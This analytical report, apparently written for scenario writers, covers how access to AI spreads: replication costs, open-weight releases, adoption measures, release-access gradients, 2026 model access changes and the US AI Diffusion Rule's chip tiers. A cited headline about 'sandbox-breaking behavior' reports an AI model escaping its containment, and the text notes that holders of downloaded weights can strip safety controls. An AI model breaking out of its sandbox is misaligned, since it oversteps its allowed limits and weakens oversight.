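A cost in dollars is a useful measure only if the newcomer can buy what it needs. Under export controls, a company may have the money for a training run but no legal way to buy the chips. If a developer can afford to repeat the V3 run but can get only 128 H800s instead of 2,048, the run will take about two and a half years, even if the chips work just as efficiently in the smaller cluster, and the frontier will have moved by the time it finishes.

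Skills are also hard to buy, because a government that matched the salaries at leading laboratories but lacked their chips might still fail to attract researchers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. But it also argues that researchers want to work where the computing power is, and that laboratories with plenty of it have produced many of the most important innovations.

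One could price such obstacles by adding a smuggler's premium or the cost of hiring a whole team from a competitor, provided a market exists, even an illegal one. Otherwise it is better to report the inputs separately, in dollars, chip-hours and experienced people, and to say which of them the actor can't get. A replication cost of "$20 million, but only with 2,000 advanced chips" is more useful than a single inflated price.

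### Capabilities given away

DeepSeek published the weights of V3, so a newcomer who wanted its abilities in 2025 could download the model for far less than $5.6 million. An actor's cost of obtaining a capability is the cost of the cheapest route open to it, whether that is building, distilling or downloading. A release can therefore cut this cost from tens of millions of dollars to almost nothing in a day, apart from the hardware needed to run the model. The smooth curve in the decline formula describes only the cost of building.

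A capability is often available in a free open-weight model long before it becomes cheap to build. If open-weight models match the frontier after four months, as Epoch AI estimated for early 2026, a capability that first cost $100 million to build would still cost $40 million at that point with *r* at 16, and $69 million with *r* at 3. Most of the people and companies that gain such a capability will get it because someone else decided to publish a model that has it.

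Downloading a model doesn't give a newcomer the training methods, experienced team or chips needed to build the next one. It does provide a teacher model, whose outputs the newcomer can use to train its own. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, expects strong open-weight models to keep replacing closed ones as teachers, which means that no provider can cut off the newcomer's access.

A scenario should give separate figures for the cost of obtaining a copy of a model and the cost of building one independently. If every leading developer stopped publishing weights in 2028, the best models already released would stay almost free. Anyone who wanted a more capable model would have to pay to build or distil one, and a country that had relied on downloads might have no one who knew how to do either.

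## Building a system, running it and using it

A country that relies on downloaded models can run systems that it couldn't have built. Most people have less control, because they use systems that somebody else runs. Building, running and using a system each have different requirements, and an actor can lose each ability in a different way.

| Hold | What it takes | How an actor can lose it |
|---|---|---|
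| Build | Training compute, data and experienced researchers | Chips or staff become unavailable |
| Run | The model's weights and machines with enough memory | The machines fail, or a landlord stops renting them out |
| Use | An account, a price one can pay, a connection, some skill, and permission from provider and government | The provider closes the account, raises the price or leaves the country |

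The middle row also needs to include the number of running copies of a model, because a criminal group may need only one while a health service may need thousands.

An organization that is good at building, running or using AI systems isn't necessarily good at the other two. A cloud company can host dozens of open-weight models without having trained any. A law firm with 5,000 chatbot accounts uses AI heavily but could neither build nor run the chatbot. A laboratory might train an excellent model but lack the chips to serve more than a few customers.

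### Microsoft's builders and users

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, published by its in-house think tank in November 2025, tries to measure by country who builds, runs and uses AI. It distinguishes between frontier builders, who create models; infrastructure builders, who supply computing power and connectivity; and users. These groups only roughly match building, running and using a system, since a country can host data centres that run only foreign models.

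Only seven countries had a model among the top 200. CTech's *Israel among global AI leaders, Microsoft report* reports how far two of them lagged behind OpenAI's GPT-5, along with user shares from the first half of 2025.

| Country | Best model's lag behind GPT-5 | People aged 15 to 64 using AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | None | 26.3% |
| China | 5.3 months (DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus) | 15.4% |
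| Israel | 11.6 months (Jamba Large 1.7) | 33.9% |
| Singapore | No model in the top 200 | 58.6% |
| United Arab Emirates | No model in the top 200 | 59.4% |

The two countries that lead in building AI systems come last in using them, and this pattern continued in the second quarter of 2026. Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) reports that 73.3% of working-age people in the Emirates used AI that quarter, compared with 18.8% worldwide. ITPro's *Microsoft says AI is causing a workforce rupture among British businesses* puts the United States in 21st place, at 33.0%.

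China's lag is within the range Epoch AI found with its own index. The count of seven countries depends on rank, so a country could drop out after a burst of American and Chinese releases even if its developers had lost no ability. The January and May 2026 editions focus on use and don't update the lags.

### How Microsoft estimates use

In *Measuring AI Diffusion*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate diffusion by multiplying the share of Microsoft users who use AI by the share of the population with a desktop device, then by a factor for mobile phones.

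The first number comes from anonymised records of Windows computers and tablets, which show visits to services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Misra and colleagues leave out anyone with less than 90 minutes of activity in a month. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that this threshold covers all tracked activity, not just time spent on AI. A person who asks a chatbot one question may therefore count the same as one who works with it all day.

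Many people refuse to send Microsoft these records, particularly in parts of Europe. Where fewer people than average agree, Misra and colleagues blend the country's figure with the world's. For example, if 40% of the tracked users in a country use AI, the world average is 20%, and people there agree half as often as average, the blended figure is 30%. This makes estimates based on little data more stable, but it also moves the estimates for unusual countries closer to the world average.

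The device figure is a scale rather than a count of people with computers. It gives 0.1 to the country with the fewest devices per person, to avoid "unrealistically low" results. If only 3% of people there had a computer, the scale would more than triple the estimate. The mobile factor is based on the assumption that people split their AI use between phone and desktop as they split the rest of their internet use. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that they probably count some people twice, and that their records are thin for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

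Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells AI services and the cloud computing behind them. In a press release on the Emirates' progress in the rankings, Microsoft also projects that it and its partners will contribute $74.4 billion to the country's economy. Its report on the UK concludes that Britain can benefit without leading in model development. That may well be true, but it also suits a company that sells access to models. Microsoft publishes its estimates for each country, but outsiders can't reproduce them because the underlying records are private.

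I trust the broad ordering more than the decimals. The United States would need to more than double its share to reach the Emirates, and the scaling can't explain a difference that large. Hungary leads the United States by 0.3 percentage points in Világgazdaság's *Van valami, amiben Magyarország maga mögé utasította az egész régiót* (2026), a difference that means very little.

National averages also hide differences within countries. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* reports AI use at 32.9% in metropolitan counties and 16.2% in rural ones. The rural figure equals the average for the Global South in the second quarter of 2026.

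### People who could use AI but don't

The share of people who use AI measures adoption, so it gives a minimum for the share who *could* use it. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) has figures that suggest a maximum.

| Share of people with | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
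| Recent use of generative AI | 27.5% | 15.4% |

In the South, between 15% and 48% of people can use AI if basic digital skills are necessary, or up to 66% if a connection is enough. These limits are rough because the rows come from different sources and years. Dividing the last row by the one above it gives 39% in the North and 32% in the South, so most of the difference between North and South seems to arise before people choose whether to use a chatbot.

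Help Net Security's *The next tech divide is written in AI diffusion* also reports that adoption is about 20% lower in countries whose main languages have little digital text. In South Korea, adoption rose quickly as models got better at Korean. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored 16 on the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. The country's user share rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 37.1% in early 2026. New government policies and a craze for AI-made cartoon images came in the same period, so the models' better Korean can't explain the whole rise.

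### Where the computers are and who controls them

The United States and China host 86% of the world's data-centre capacity, by Microsoft's count. Lehdonvirta and colleagues' census of AI chips on public clouds, summarised in *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026), also shows a small number of countries hosting most of the advanced capacity. It divides countries into a "Compute North" with enough capacity to develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mainly deploy it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity.

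These groups match the distinction between building, running and using a system better than Microsoft's infrastructure figure does. People in the desert group can use AI only through machines abroad. However, the census covers only public clouds, so it leaves out the private clusters on which a company or an army might train its systems.

A country doesn't necessarily control the data centres on its territory. *Beyond Training* describes work by Hawkins and colleagues that distinguishes the country where a data centre stands, the nationality of the company that operates it and the nationality of the company that supplied its chips. A data centre in Brazil with an American operator and American chips would be Brazilian only in its location.

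*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, explains why it matters who operates a data centre. The governments of the host country, the operator's home country and the users' country may all claim authority over the same data centre. The US government has such claims to most of the world's computing capacity. A map of data centre locations will therefore overstate how many countries could keep running AI if the US government objected.

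### Running a model at home

Epoch AI found in 2025 that anyone with a good gaming computer can run models that match the frontier of less than a year earlier. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* lists the finding among the year's most popular. The original text, copied on Longterm Wiki, puts the lag at 6 to 12 months for a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a graphics card that cost under $2,500. Epoch compared open-weight models of up to 40 billion parameters, which fit on the card, with the best models of any kind on four benchmarks. It warns that the lag in real work may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests.

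The RTX 5090's memory limits the size of the model it can run. A parameter compressed to four bits takes half a byte, so 40 billion of them need 20 gigabytes, and the card has 32. The best open-weight models are far larger. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, has about a trillion parameters, which take 500 gigabytes at the same compression. It uses only a small part of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), but that part changes from token to token, so a machine needs quick access to all of them. That would take sixteen RTX 5090s, or about $40,000 at Epoch's price, not counting the computers to house the cards or extra memory for the text being processed.

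A small company could afford this, but most households couldn't, so the lag for running a model depends on who is running it. Organisations can run the best downloadable system. Individuals face a longer lag because they have to wait until somebody fits the same ability into a smaller model. A scenario that has "anyone" running frontier-level AI at home should use the lag for individuals.

### Cheap tokens and expensive tasks

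For people who pay for a service, the usual evidence of wider access is the price per token. At equal performance, it fell by a factor of more than ten between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI, though unevenly across tasks. But few people want tokens for their own sake. If a user retries until an attempt succeeds, the average price of a completed task is

price per task = (price per token × tokens per attempt + cost of checking) / success rate

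Suppose one model charges $1 per million tokens, uses 200,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, while a second charges $10 per million tokens, uses 50,000 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time. Without any checking, a completed task costs $1.00 with the first model and about $0.56 with the second. If a person spends $2 of working time checking each attempt, the costs rise to $11.00 and about $2.78, so the first model costs about four times as much per completed task despite its cheaper tokens.

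In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues came closer to measuring task prices by collecting the cost of running whole benchmarks. They found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, but that much of the progress in top scores has depended on more expensive models. Users can therefore see both the access effect and the performance effect, as matching an earlier best score becomes much cheaper while reaching the current best becomes more expensive.

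Benchmark prices leave out the cost of having a person check the answers, which doesn't fall nearly as fast. Tokens could become a hundred times cheaper while a lawyer's bill for checking a translated contract barely changes. For a scenario about access, I'd quote the price of one completed task at a stated quality, such as translating a contract well enough for a lawyer to sign it off.

### Does it matter who builds first?

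Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the race to build AI gets too much attention. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through their whole economy than from being first to invent it.

The argument needs several premises:

- A general-purpose technology raises productivity through many uses in many industries, so a lead in one industry captures little of the gain.
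- The gains take decades, because firms have to reorganise their work around the technology.
- An inventor can't keep the technology to itself for that long.
- Countries differ in how well they absorb it, largely because some train many more ordinary engineers than others.
- Sustained economic growth eventually becomes national power.

Ding's historical cases support his argument fairly well. Germany led in the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread machine tools and mechanical engineering more widely and became the leading economy. Japan was ahead in important parts of the electronics industry in the 1980s, yet American firms adopted computers across more of the economy. But with so few cases, it is hard to rule out other explanations, such as the size of the American market.

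Ding's theory also needs a better measure than user share. A Federal Reserve (2025) note compares countries on the International Monetary Fund's index of AI preparedness, which ranks the United States third and France 22nd. On Microsoft's measure of AI use in early 2026, France was fifth and the United States 21st. Either preparedness or the number of chatbot users has little to do with how well a country absorbs AI. I suspect the number of users is the weaker measure, because Ding is concerned with how deeply industries change.

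The most serious objection is that AI might automate AI research. Suppose a leader is four months ahead when its systems begin to do research ten times as fast as its staff could. In the next four months, it makes as much progress as its staff would have made in forty. If its rival then automates research equally well, the lag is still four months, but the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index grows from 5 points to 50. Ding's second and third premises would both be in doubt, since the decisive events might be over before anyone could copy the leader.

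This objection assumes that research will speed up a great deal, even though experiments will still need scarce computing time, and that the leader will turn its advantage into power before the others catch up. If that power comes from economic growth, factories, hospitals and offices have to change how they work, so Ding's argument applies again. If it comes from breaking into an opponent's military networks, a few hundred people and one data centre might be enough.

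So the disagreement depends partly on whether the most important uses of AI need many users. Either way, a scenario set that ends in 2030 is a weak test of Ding's claim, because he describes changes that take decades. By 2030, a country could be absorbing AI better than all its rivals and still have gained little power from it.

### Matching the hold to the question

For misuse, the number of people who can *run* a capable model matters most, because no provider can monitor or withdraw a private copy. An individual with one graphics card gets a given capability later than a gang with $40,000, so scenarios need a separate date for each.

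Bargaining power depends more on who can build AI systems than on who uses them. A government that wants better terms from a supplier has to be able to switch to another, so the number of independent builders is a good first measure. Heavy use can weaken the government's position. If three-quarters of a country's workers rely on services from two foreign companies, both sides know how much losing those services would hurt. Users in Transformation Economy, where use is high and building is concentrated, would face this problem. A country without a frontier developer may still have something to trade, such as chip-making equipment, cheap electricity or a large market.

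Economic gain depends on how deeply AI is used as well as how widely. Világgazdaság reports that Microsoft itself says a high share of users doesn't show how much a country profits. In Microsoft's survey of 20,000 workers who use AI, the perceived effect of AI was more than twice as strongly linked to factors such as company culture and management support as to the workers' own attitudes. Workers' beliefs about AI's effect may differ from what their firms' accounts show, but the result fits Ding's premise about reorganising work. A scenario about growth should therefore give hours of use or completed tasks in particular industries. Who trained the model hardly matters to such a scenario, as long as the supply continues.

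Building, running and using a system create different degrees of dependence on outside suppliers. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) notes that export controls, sanctions and the concentration of platforms have already let outsiders restrict access to computing. If a foreign provider cut off a whole country, those who only used its service would lose access immediately. Those who run an open-weight model on their own machines would keep it, but if it was four months behind the frontier at the cut-off and no newer weights reached them, it would be sixteen months behind a year later. Only those who build their own systems could keep improving them, and they would need a supply of chips.

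American services already face restrictions of this kind in China, Russia, Cuba and Belarus, where Microsoft estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89%, 43%, 49% and 56% respectively. DeepSeek publishes its weights and also offers a free chatbot, but the two give very different protection against losing access. A Cuban who uses the chatbot depends on a Chinese supplier instead of an American one, and that supplier can also end the service.

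*Beyond Training* describes how cloud companies will promise to process a customer's data within a chosen region. This promise covers only the location of the machines, the first of Hawkins and colleagues' three levels, so a foreign operator can still switch them off. A ministry that wants a fallback needs the model weights, machines that it or a domestic company operates, and enough spare chips to last until it can buy more.

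## Access regimes as categories

Whether a ministry can get a model's weights depends on the access regime the developer has chosen. These regimes are categories rather than numbers, so a scenario writer needs to list them and know whether the list is ordered from less access to more.

### Six levels of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the ways developers released generative systems between 2018 and 2022 into six levels. Irene Solaiman works at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download.

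| Level | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Judge the system only by what its developer publishes, if anything | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Whatever the current stage allows | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Type a request into the developer's website or app and get a result | Midjourney, an image generator |
| Cloud-based or API | Send requests from one's own software, test the model systematically, and sometimes train it further | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
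| Downloadable | Run the model privately, inspect and retrain it, and remove its safety controls | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Also study the training data and code, and try to rebuild the system | BLOOM, by the BigScience research community |

Developers can also gate a hosted, API or downloadable system by restricting who can use it. Solaiman treats this as a separate decision from the level of access. Gating works better for systems on a developer's own servers than for downloadable ones, because anyone who has the files can pass them on.

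The levels from hosted access upwards are in a sensible order, because each one gives the recipient more to work with and leaves the developer with less control over misuse. Even the step from a website to an API matters. The research group EleutherAI used GPT-3's API to work out the sizes of the models behind it, which OpenAI had not disclosed for the service.

Staged release moves a model through the other access levels over time, so it doesn't belong on the same scale. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while researchers studied possible harms, and today anyone can download it. Stability AI planned to move its image generator, Stable Diffusion, from hosted access to published weights in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened. A scenario that describes a single date should give the access level reached by then and describe the release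 schedule in the narrative.

Solaiman found that large companies released their models less openly after GPT-2. Chinese developers have since reversed part of that trend, and the Government Office for Science now describes China as the leader in open-weight systems.

### What people need in order to use a release

Some people cannot use a model even after it is published. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which makes part of a system available, from access, which also includes what people need to use it. The paper sorts those needs into resourcing (machines and money), technical usability (such as interfaces, skills, licences and eligibility rules) and utility (whether the system is useful to the person who has it).

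In a comparison of four leading models of early 2025, running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B at full precision and with its longest inputs took twelve Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $300,000 excluding servers. DeepSeek-V3 needed eight H200s, which cost $256,000. Yet customers of DeepSeek's API paid $1.10 per million output tokens, compared with $15 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-4. A small charity could afford V3 only as a service, so it would be an API customer like any other even though V3's weights are published.

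Users could fine-tune all four models, including the two closed ones, so modifying a model does not require open weights. With open weights, however, users can do so without the developer's permission or knowledge.

The order can reverse again when the models are ranked by their utility to a particular user. Of the four, only V3 had Zulu on its list of languages, so a Zulu-speaking teacher might get more from it. A radiographer might get more from GPT-4, because only the closed models accepted images.

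Access can also widen when developers release smaller models, without a new decision about an old model. Solaiman and colleagues note that smaller versions of DeepSeek's R1 could run on a personal computer, and that Small 3, from the French developer Mistral, continued a trend towards smaller models.

*Beyond Release* works well as a checklist but less well as a scheme for coding scenarios. It has more than a dozen variables, acknowledges that its three groups overlap, and gives no rule for combining them. A scenario writer can get most of the benefit from three questions that the paper also discusses: who has access, how much they can do, and whether anyone can stop them later.

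### Breadth, depth and reversibility

Breadth is the number of people or organisations that a regime admits. Depth is what they can do with the model. Reversibility is how easily the developer or a government can end their access.

Breadth usually shrinks as depth increases. Let B(*d*) be the number of actors with access at least as deep as *d*. One regime is more open than another if its B(*d*) is at least as high at every depth and higher at some. If each regime has a higher B(*d*) than the other at some depth, neither is more open overall.

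Suppose one company offers a free chat service to a billion people, while another publishes a model's weights under a research-only licence, and 50,000 people have the hardware to run that model. The chat service reaches 20,000 times as many people at the depth of asking questions, but only the weights reach anyone at the depth of retraining the model without supervision. Solaiman's gradient would rate the weights as more open, even though far fewer people can use them.

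The licence makes the comparison even harder, because it restricts only those who obey it. A hospital's lawyers would stop it from using a research-only model on patients, but a criminal group would download the weights anyway. The chat service is therefore more open than the weights for the hospital, but less open for the criminals. Custom licences are common. Alibaba, for instance, gave the smaller models in its Qwen2 family more permissive terms than the larger ones.

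Vetted access to full capabilities is just as hard to rank against public access to a limited version. Anthropic offers both, and *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable is for the general public and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. Both are at the API access level of the gradient and differ only in how access is restricted.

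For most customers, the difference in depth between Mythos and Fable is small. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable on a test of scientific research tasks. But a security team that wants to test a hospital's network by breaking into it would notice the difference immediately. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's safeguards block such requests, and a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

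Access can be deeper for one capability than for another. The Decoder reported that selected researchers would get an earlier version, Fable 5, without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards. A security team might need the opposite. Neither group would have deeper access overall, so a scenario should state the depth of access for the capability that its conclusions depend on.

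Reversibility can differ even when breadth and depth are nearly the same. For example, a developer could let 100 universities retrain a model freely, either on the developer's own servers or by sending them the weights. The researchers can do much the same work either way, but the developer can end their access only if the model stays on its servers.

As a single scale, Solaiman's order is a reasonable rough measure of how much control the developer has given up, since deep access often comes with weights that nobody can take back. But it would often mislead a writer who wanted to know how many people can use AI, because many more people use chat services than run models.

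### Who got access in 2026

Access to the strongest American models changed several times in 2026, and the most eventful case was Anthropic's.

On 7 April, Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of technology and security firms. Nolan (2026) reported that the company worried that the model could make large cyberattacks more likely. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic added roughly 150 partners to the existing 50 or so. By then the original partners had found over 10,000 serious security flaws, so even narrow access can have wide effects if those who have it maintain widely used software.

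A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Vetted partners could use its sibling model, Mythos 5.

Public access lasted three days. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for foreign nationals, and the company disabled them for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

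Americans lost access because Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality in real time. A provider can withdraw access only as selectively as it can identify its users. A group of US organisations got Mythos 5 back first, under a separate government approval (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

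Anthropic released later versions of the public and vetted products at the same time. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that Fable 5.1 was generally available, while only vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences could use Mythos 5.1. The 5.2 versions followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists paying subscribers, API customers and users of three large cloud services among those who can use the public version.

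The boundary between the two products has also become less sharp. Help Net Security reports that business customers can now use Mythos 5.2, without vetting, inside a tool that scans their code for security holes. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocked requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, so the change may mostly have removed mistaken blocks. It let legitimate users do more with the model but did not give anyone new access to it.

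Google widened access faster. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first gave access only to approved teams at organisations vetted under its Fairwind programme, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. These partners may not resell or share their access. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* describes them as governments and trusted partners. Two weeks later, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers, but not free users, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Vetted defenders still get a version with specialised cyber capabilities, according to The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*.

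OpenAI's approach is similar. By June, it was giving unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, Axios reported. When it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, OpenAI reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

Chinese developers kept publishing model weights. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, less than two weeks after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to its partners.

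The public waited nine weeks for access to the first Mythos-level model, two weeks for Argon, and not at all for Anthropic's later versions. Differences in depth of access lasted longer. At both Anthropic and Google, restricted access began as a stage before public release and has become a permanent tier for users with special needs.

### From restricted access to a free download

The Mythos case provides real intervals to compare with the staged access in the Government Office for Science's Take-Off scenario. The intervals are measured from 7 April for Mythos Preview and, for Take-Off, from the stage when only the US government has access to the leading system.

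| Step | Mythos-level capability, 2026 | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|
| First users outside the developer | About 50 organisations, day 0 | US government, from the start |
| Wider restricted access | About 150 more organisations, day 56 | Five Eyes, after about three months |
| Public access | Day 63 with safeguards; withdrawn on day 66, restored on day 85 | After about six months |
| Open-weight equivalent | About six to nine months (estimate) | No date, and notable developers no longer publish weights |

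The last step for 2026 is an estimate because it depends on what counts as equivalent. By Raschka's December figure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier in general capability, level with the best scores from around September. An open-weight model had therefore probably passed Fable 5's June level by December, eight to nine months after the restricted release and about six months after the public one.

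For cyber tasks, Barry's lag of six to seven months puts the arrival of an open-weight equivalent between early October and early November if we count from Mythos Preview, or between early December and early January if we count from the release of Fable 5. Neither starting point is ideal, since the partners had the capability in April but the public version has never offered all of it. For misuse, the open-weight equivalent of Mythos matters more than that of Fable, because users can strip the safeguards from a model they run themselves.

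Public access came about three times as fast in 2026 as in Take-Off. Part of the difference may come from the starting points, since Anthropic must have finished Mythos Preview some time before its partners received it. The order of admission also differs, because Take-Off admits users by country and Anthropic mostly admitted them by purpose. A foreign company that maintained important software could get access within eight weeks. Anthropic says the 150 new organisations were in more than fifteen countries.

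The June order was closer to Take-Off, but stricter in that it did not distinguish between allies and rivals, so British and Australian customers lost access along with everyone else. A scenario writer could reasonably combine the two patterns, with fast public release in normal times and a government that can suspend it overnight.

### Coding a world with several regimes

In any realistic future, many access regimes will operate at once. To give the whole world a single category, a scenario writer has to decide which regime counts. Three rules for deciding are worth considering.

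The best-model rule uses the access regime of the most capable model. If only released models count, the regime for general work in November 2026 is a paid public service with safeguards. By Anthropic's own figures, Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on nearly every general test for which Anthropic had their scores, except in business workflows. For advanced cyber work, the regime is vetted access.

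This rule is easy to apply but unstable. If we treat Anthropic's strongest model as the best during the spring and summer, the code changed five times in 85 days. It became "vetted" on 7 April, "public" on 9 June and "closed" on 12 June, changed again when some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5, and returned to "public" on 1 July. Coders should therefore classify a scenario for 2030 by the regime in force for most of the year.

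The most-open rule codes a capability tier by the loosest regime under which anyone offers a model in that tier. It suits questions about misuse, since attackers can choose whichever model has the fewest controls. The result depends on where the tier starts. On Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, a tier starting at 150 is coded "public download" because it includes Kimi K2.6, while one starting at 155 is coded "hosted".

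The share-of-use rule reports each regime's share of all use, or at least the largest share. For 2026, the largest by number of people is almost certainly public hosted access, given ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of weekly users. Many people who use chat services don't get the best model. For example, free Gemini users didn't get access to Argon when it opened.

Each access regime's share has to come with its unit, such as users or requests, because some users do far more than others. Anthropic had Fable 5.2 coordinate over 1,000 AI agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Suppose 1,000 people each send ten requests a day to a free chatbot, while one firm's agents send 90,000 a day to a model on its own machines. If the firm counts as one user, the chatbot has 99.9% of the users but only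 10% of the requests.

The table applies the three rules to 2026 and to three of the Government Office for Science's scenarios. The most-open rule uses a tier of models no more than a year behind the frontier, and the last column counts people or businesses.

| World | Best model | Most open regime in the tier | Largest share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Paid public service with safeguards | Public download | Public hosted services |
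| Open Frontier | Proprietary, with use limited by scarce compute | Probably public download | Open-weight models, for most business uses |
| Transformation Economy | Services of two US companies | Hosted, since open weights are 18 months behind | Services of the same two companies |
| Take-Off | US government only | At least public hosted access, six months behind | Probably public hosted services |

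Late 2026 gets a different code in each column of the table. It resembles Transformation Economy when coded by its best model and Open Frontier when coded by the most open regime in the tier. The table also shows which codes the scenarios leave uncertain. In Take-Off, the US partnership directs millions of AI workers, so most use might fall under exclusive access if counted by requests rather than people.

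If a scenario set has room for only one code, the set's purpose should determine which one. A set about crime or terrorism should use the most-open rule, with the tier placed at the level of capability where the danger begins. A set about dependence on foreign suppliers can use the best-model rule, and a set about economic growth needs shares of use.

None of the rules records reversibility, so the writer should add who could end the access and how quickly. A full entry for late 2026 would then fit on a few lines:

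- Best released model: a paid public service with safeguards, and vetted access for advanced cyber work. The provider or the US government could end either within a day.
- Most open regime within a year of the frontier: public download, which nobody can reverse.
- Largest share of people: public hosted services, which each provider can close to its own users.

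## Country tiers in the US AI Diffusion Rule

Governments can also restrict access to AI, usually by controlling the chips. In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule sorted countries into three groups and set out how many advanced chips each could import. Its stated aim was to regulate "the global diffusion" of the most advanced models and large clusters of chips. Four months later, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule. The rule is still useful to scenario writers because its drafters had to turn a vague idea about who should have advanced AI into numbers that an exporter could check.

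### Three groups of countries

The rule names the favoured countries, defines the restricted group by an existing list of arms embargoes, and puts all other countries in a middle tier. The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured | The US and 18 allies, such as the UK, Japan, Germany and Taiwan | No cap | Allowed, if stored securely |
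| Middle | All other countries | Licences up to a cap, then refusal | Refusal presumed |
| Restricted | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran | Refusal presumed | Refusal presumed |

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) counts about 120 countries in the middle group.

A company's group depended on both where its ultimate parent had its headquarters and where the chips would go. A Chinese-owned data centre in Germany therefore counted as Chinese, and a Polish company's German subsidiary could not use the exemption for allies.

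Each middle-tier country could import chips with a combined "total processing performance" of up to 790 million units between 2025 and 2027. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count toward this cap. A government could raise its cap by up to 100% by giving the United States assurances. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) had a list for countries that had done so, but it was empty when the rule came out and stayed empty.

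BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* exempted small orders from the licence requirement. A buyer outside the restricted group could receive up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance each calendar year. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not exceed it by ordering through subsidiaries.

Operators of large data centres could apply for one of two kinds of approved status. Both required operators to meet security requirements and report regularly on where the chips were.

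- Universal status was for companies headquartered in the favoured group. They could build in any country outside the restricted group, but could place no more than 25% of their total AI computing power outside the favoured countries, and no more than 7% in any single country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.
- National status was open to companies from the favoured and middle groups, and covered one country at a time. Each company had its own allocation in that country, which rose from 633 million units in early 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027.

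Chips under either status did not count against the host country's cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. A country could therefore have hosted many more chips than the cap alone allowed. A single company with national status could have held more than six times the country's cap by 2027. An American cloud company with a million H100 chips could have put 70,000 of them in Brazil, which is also more than the cap.

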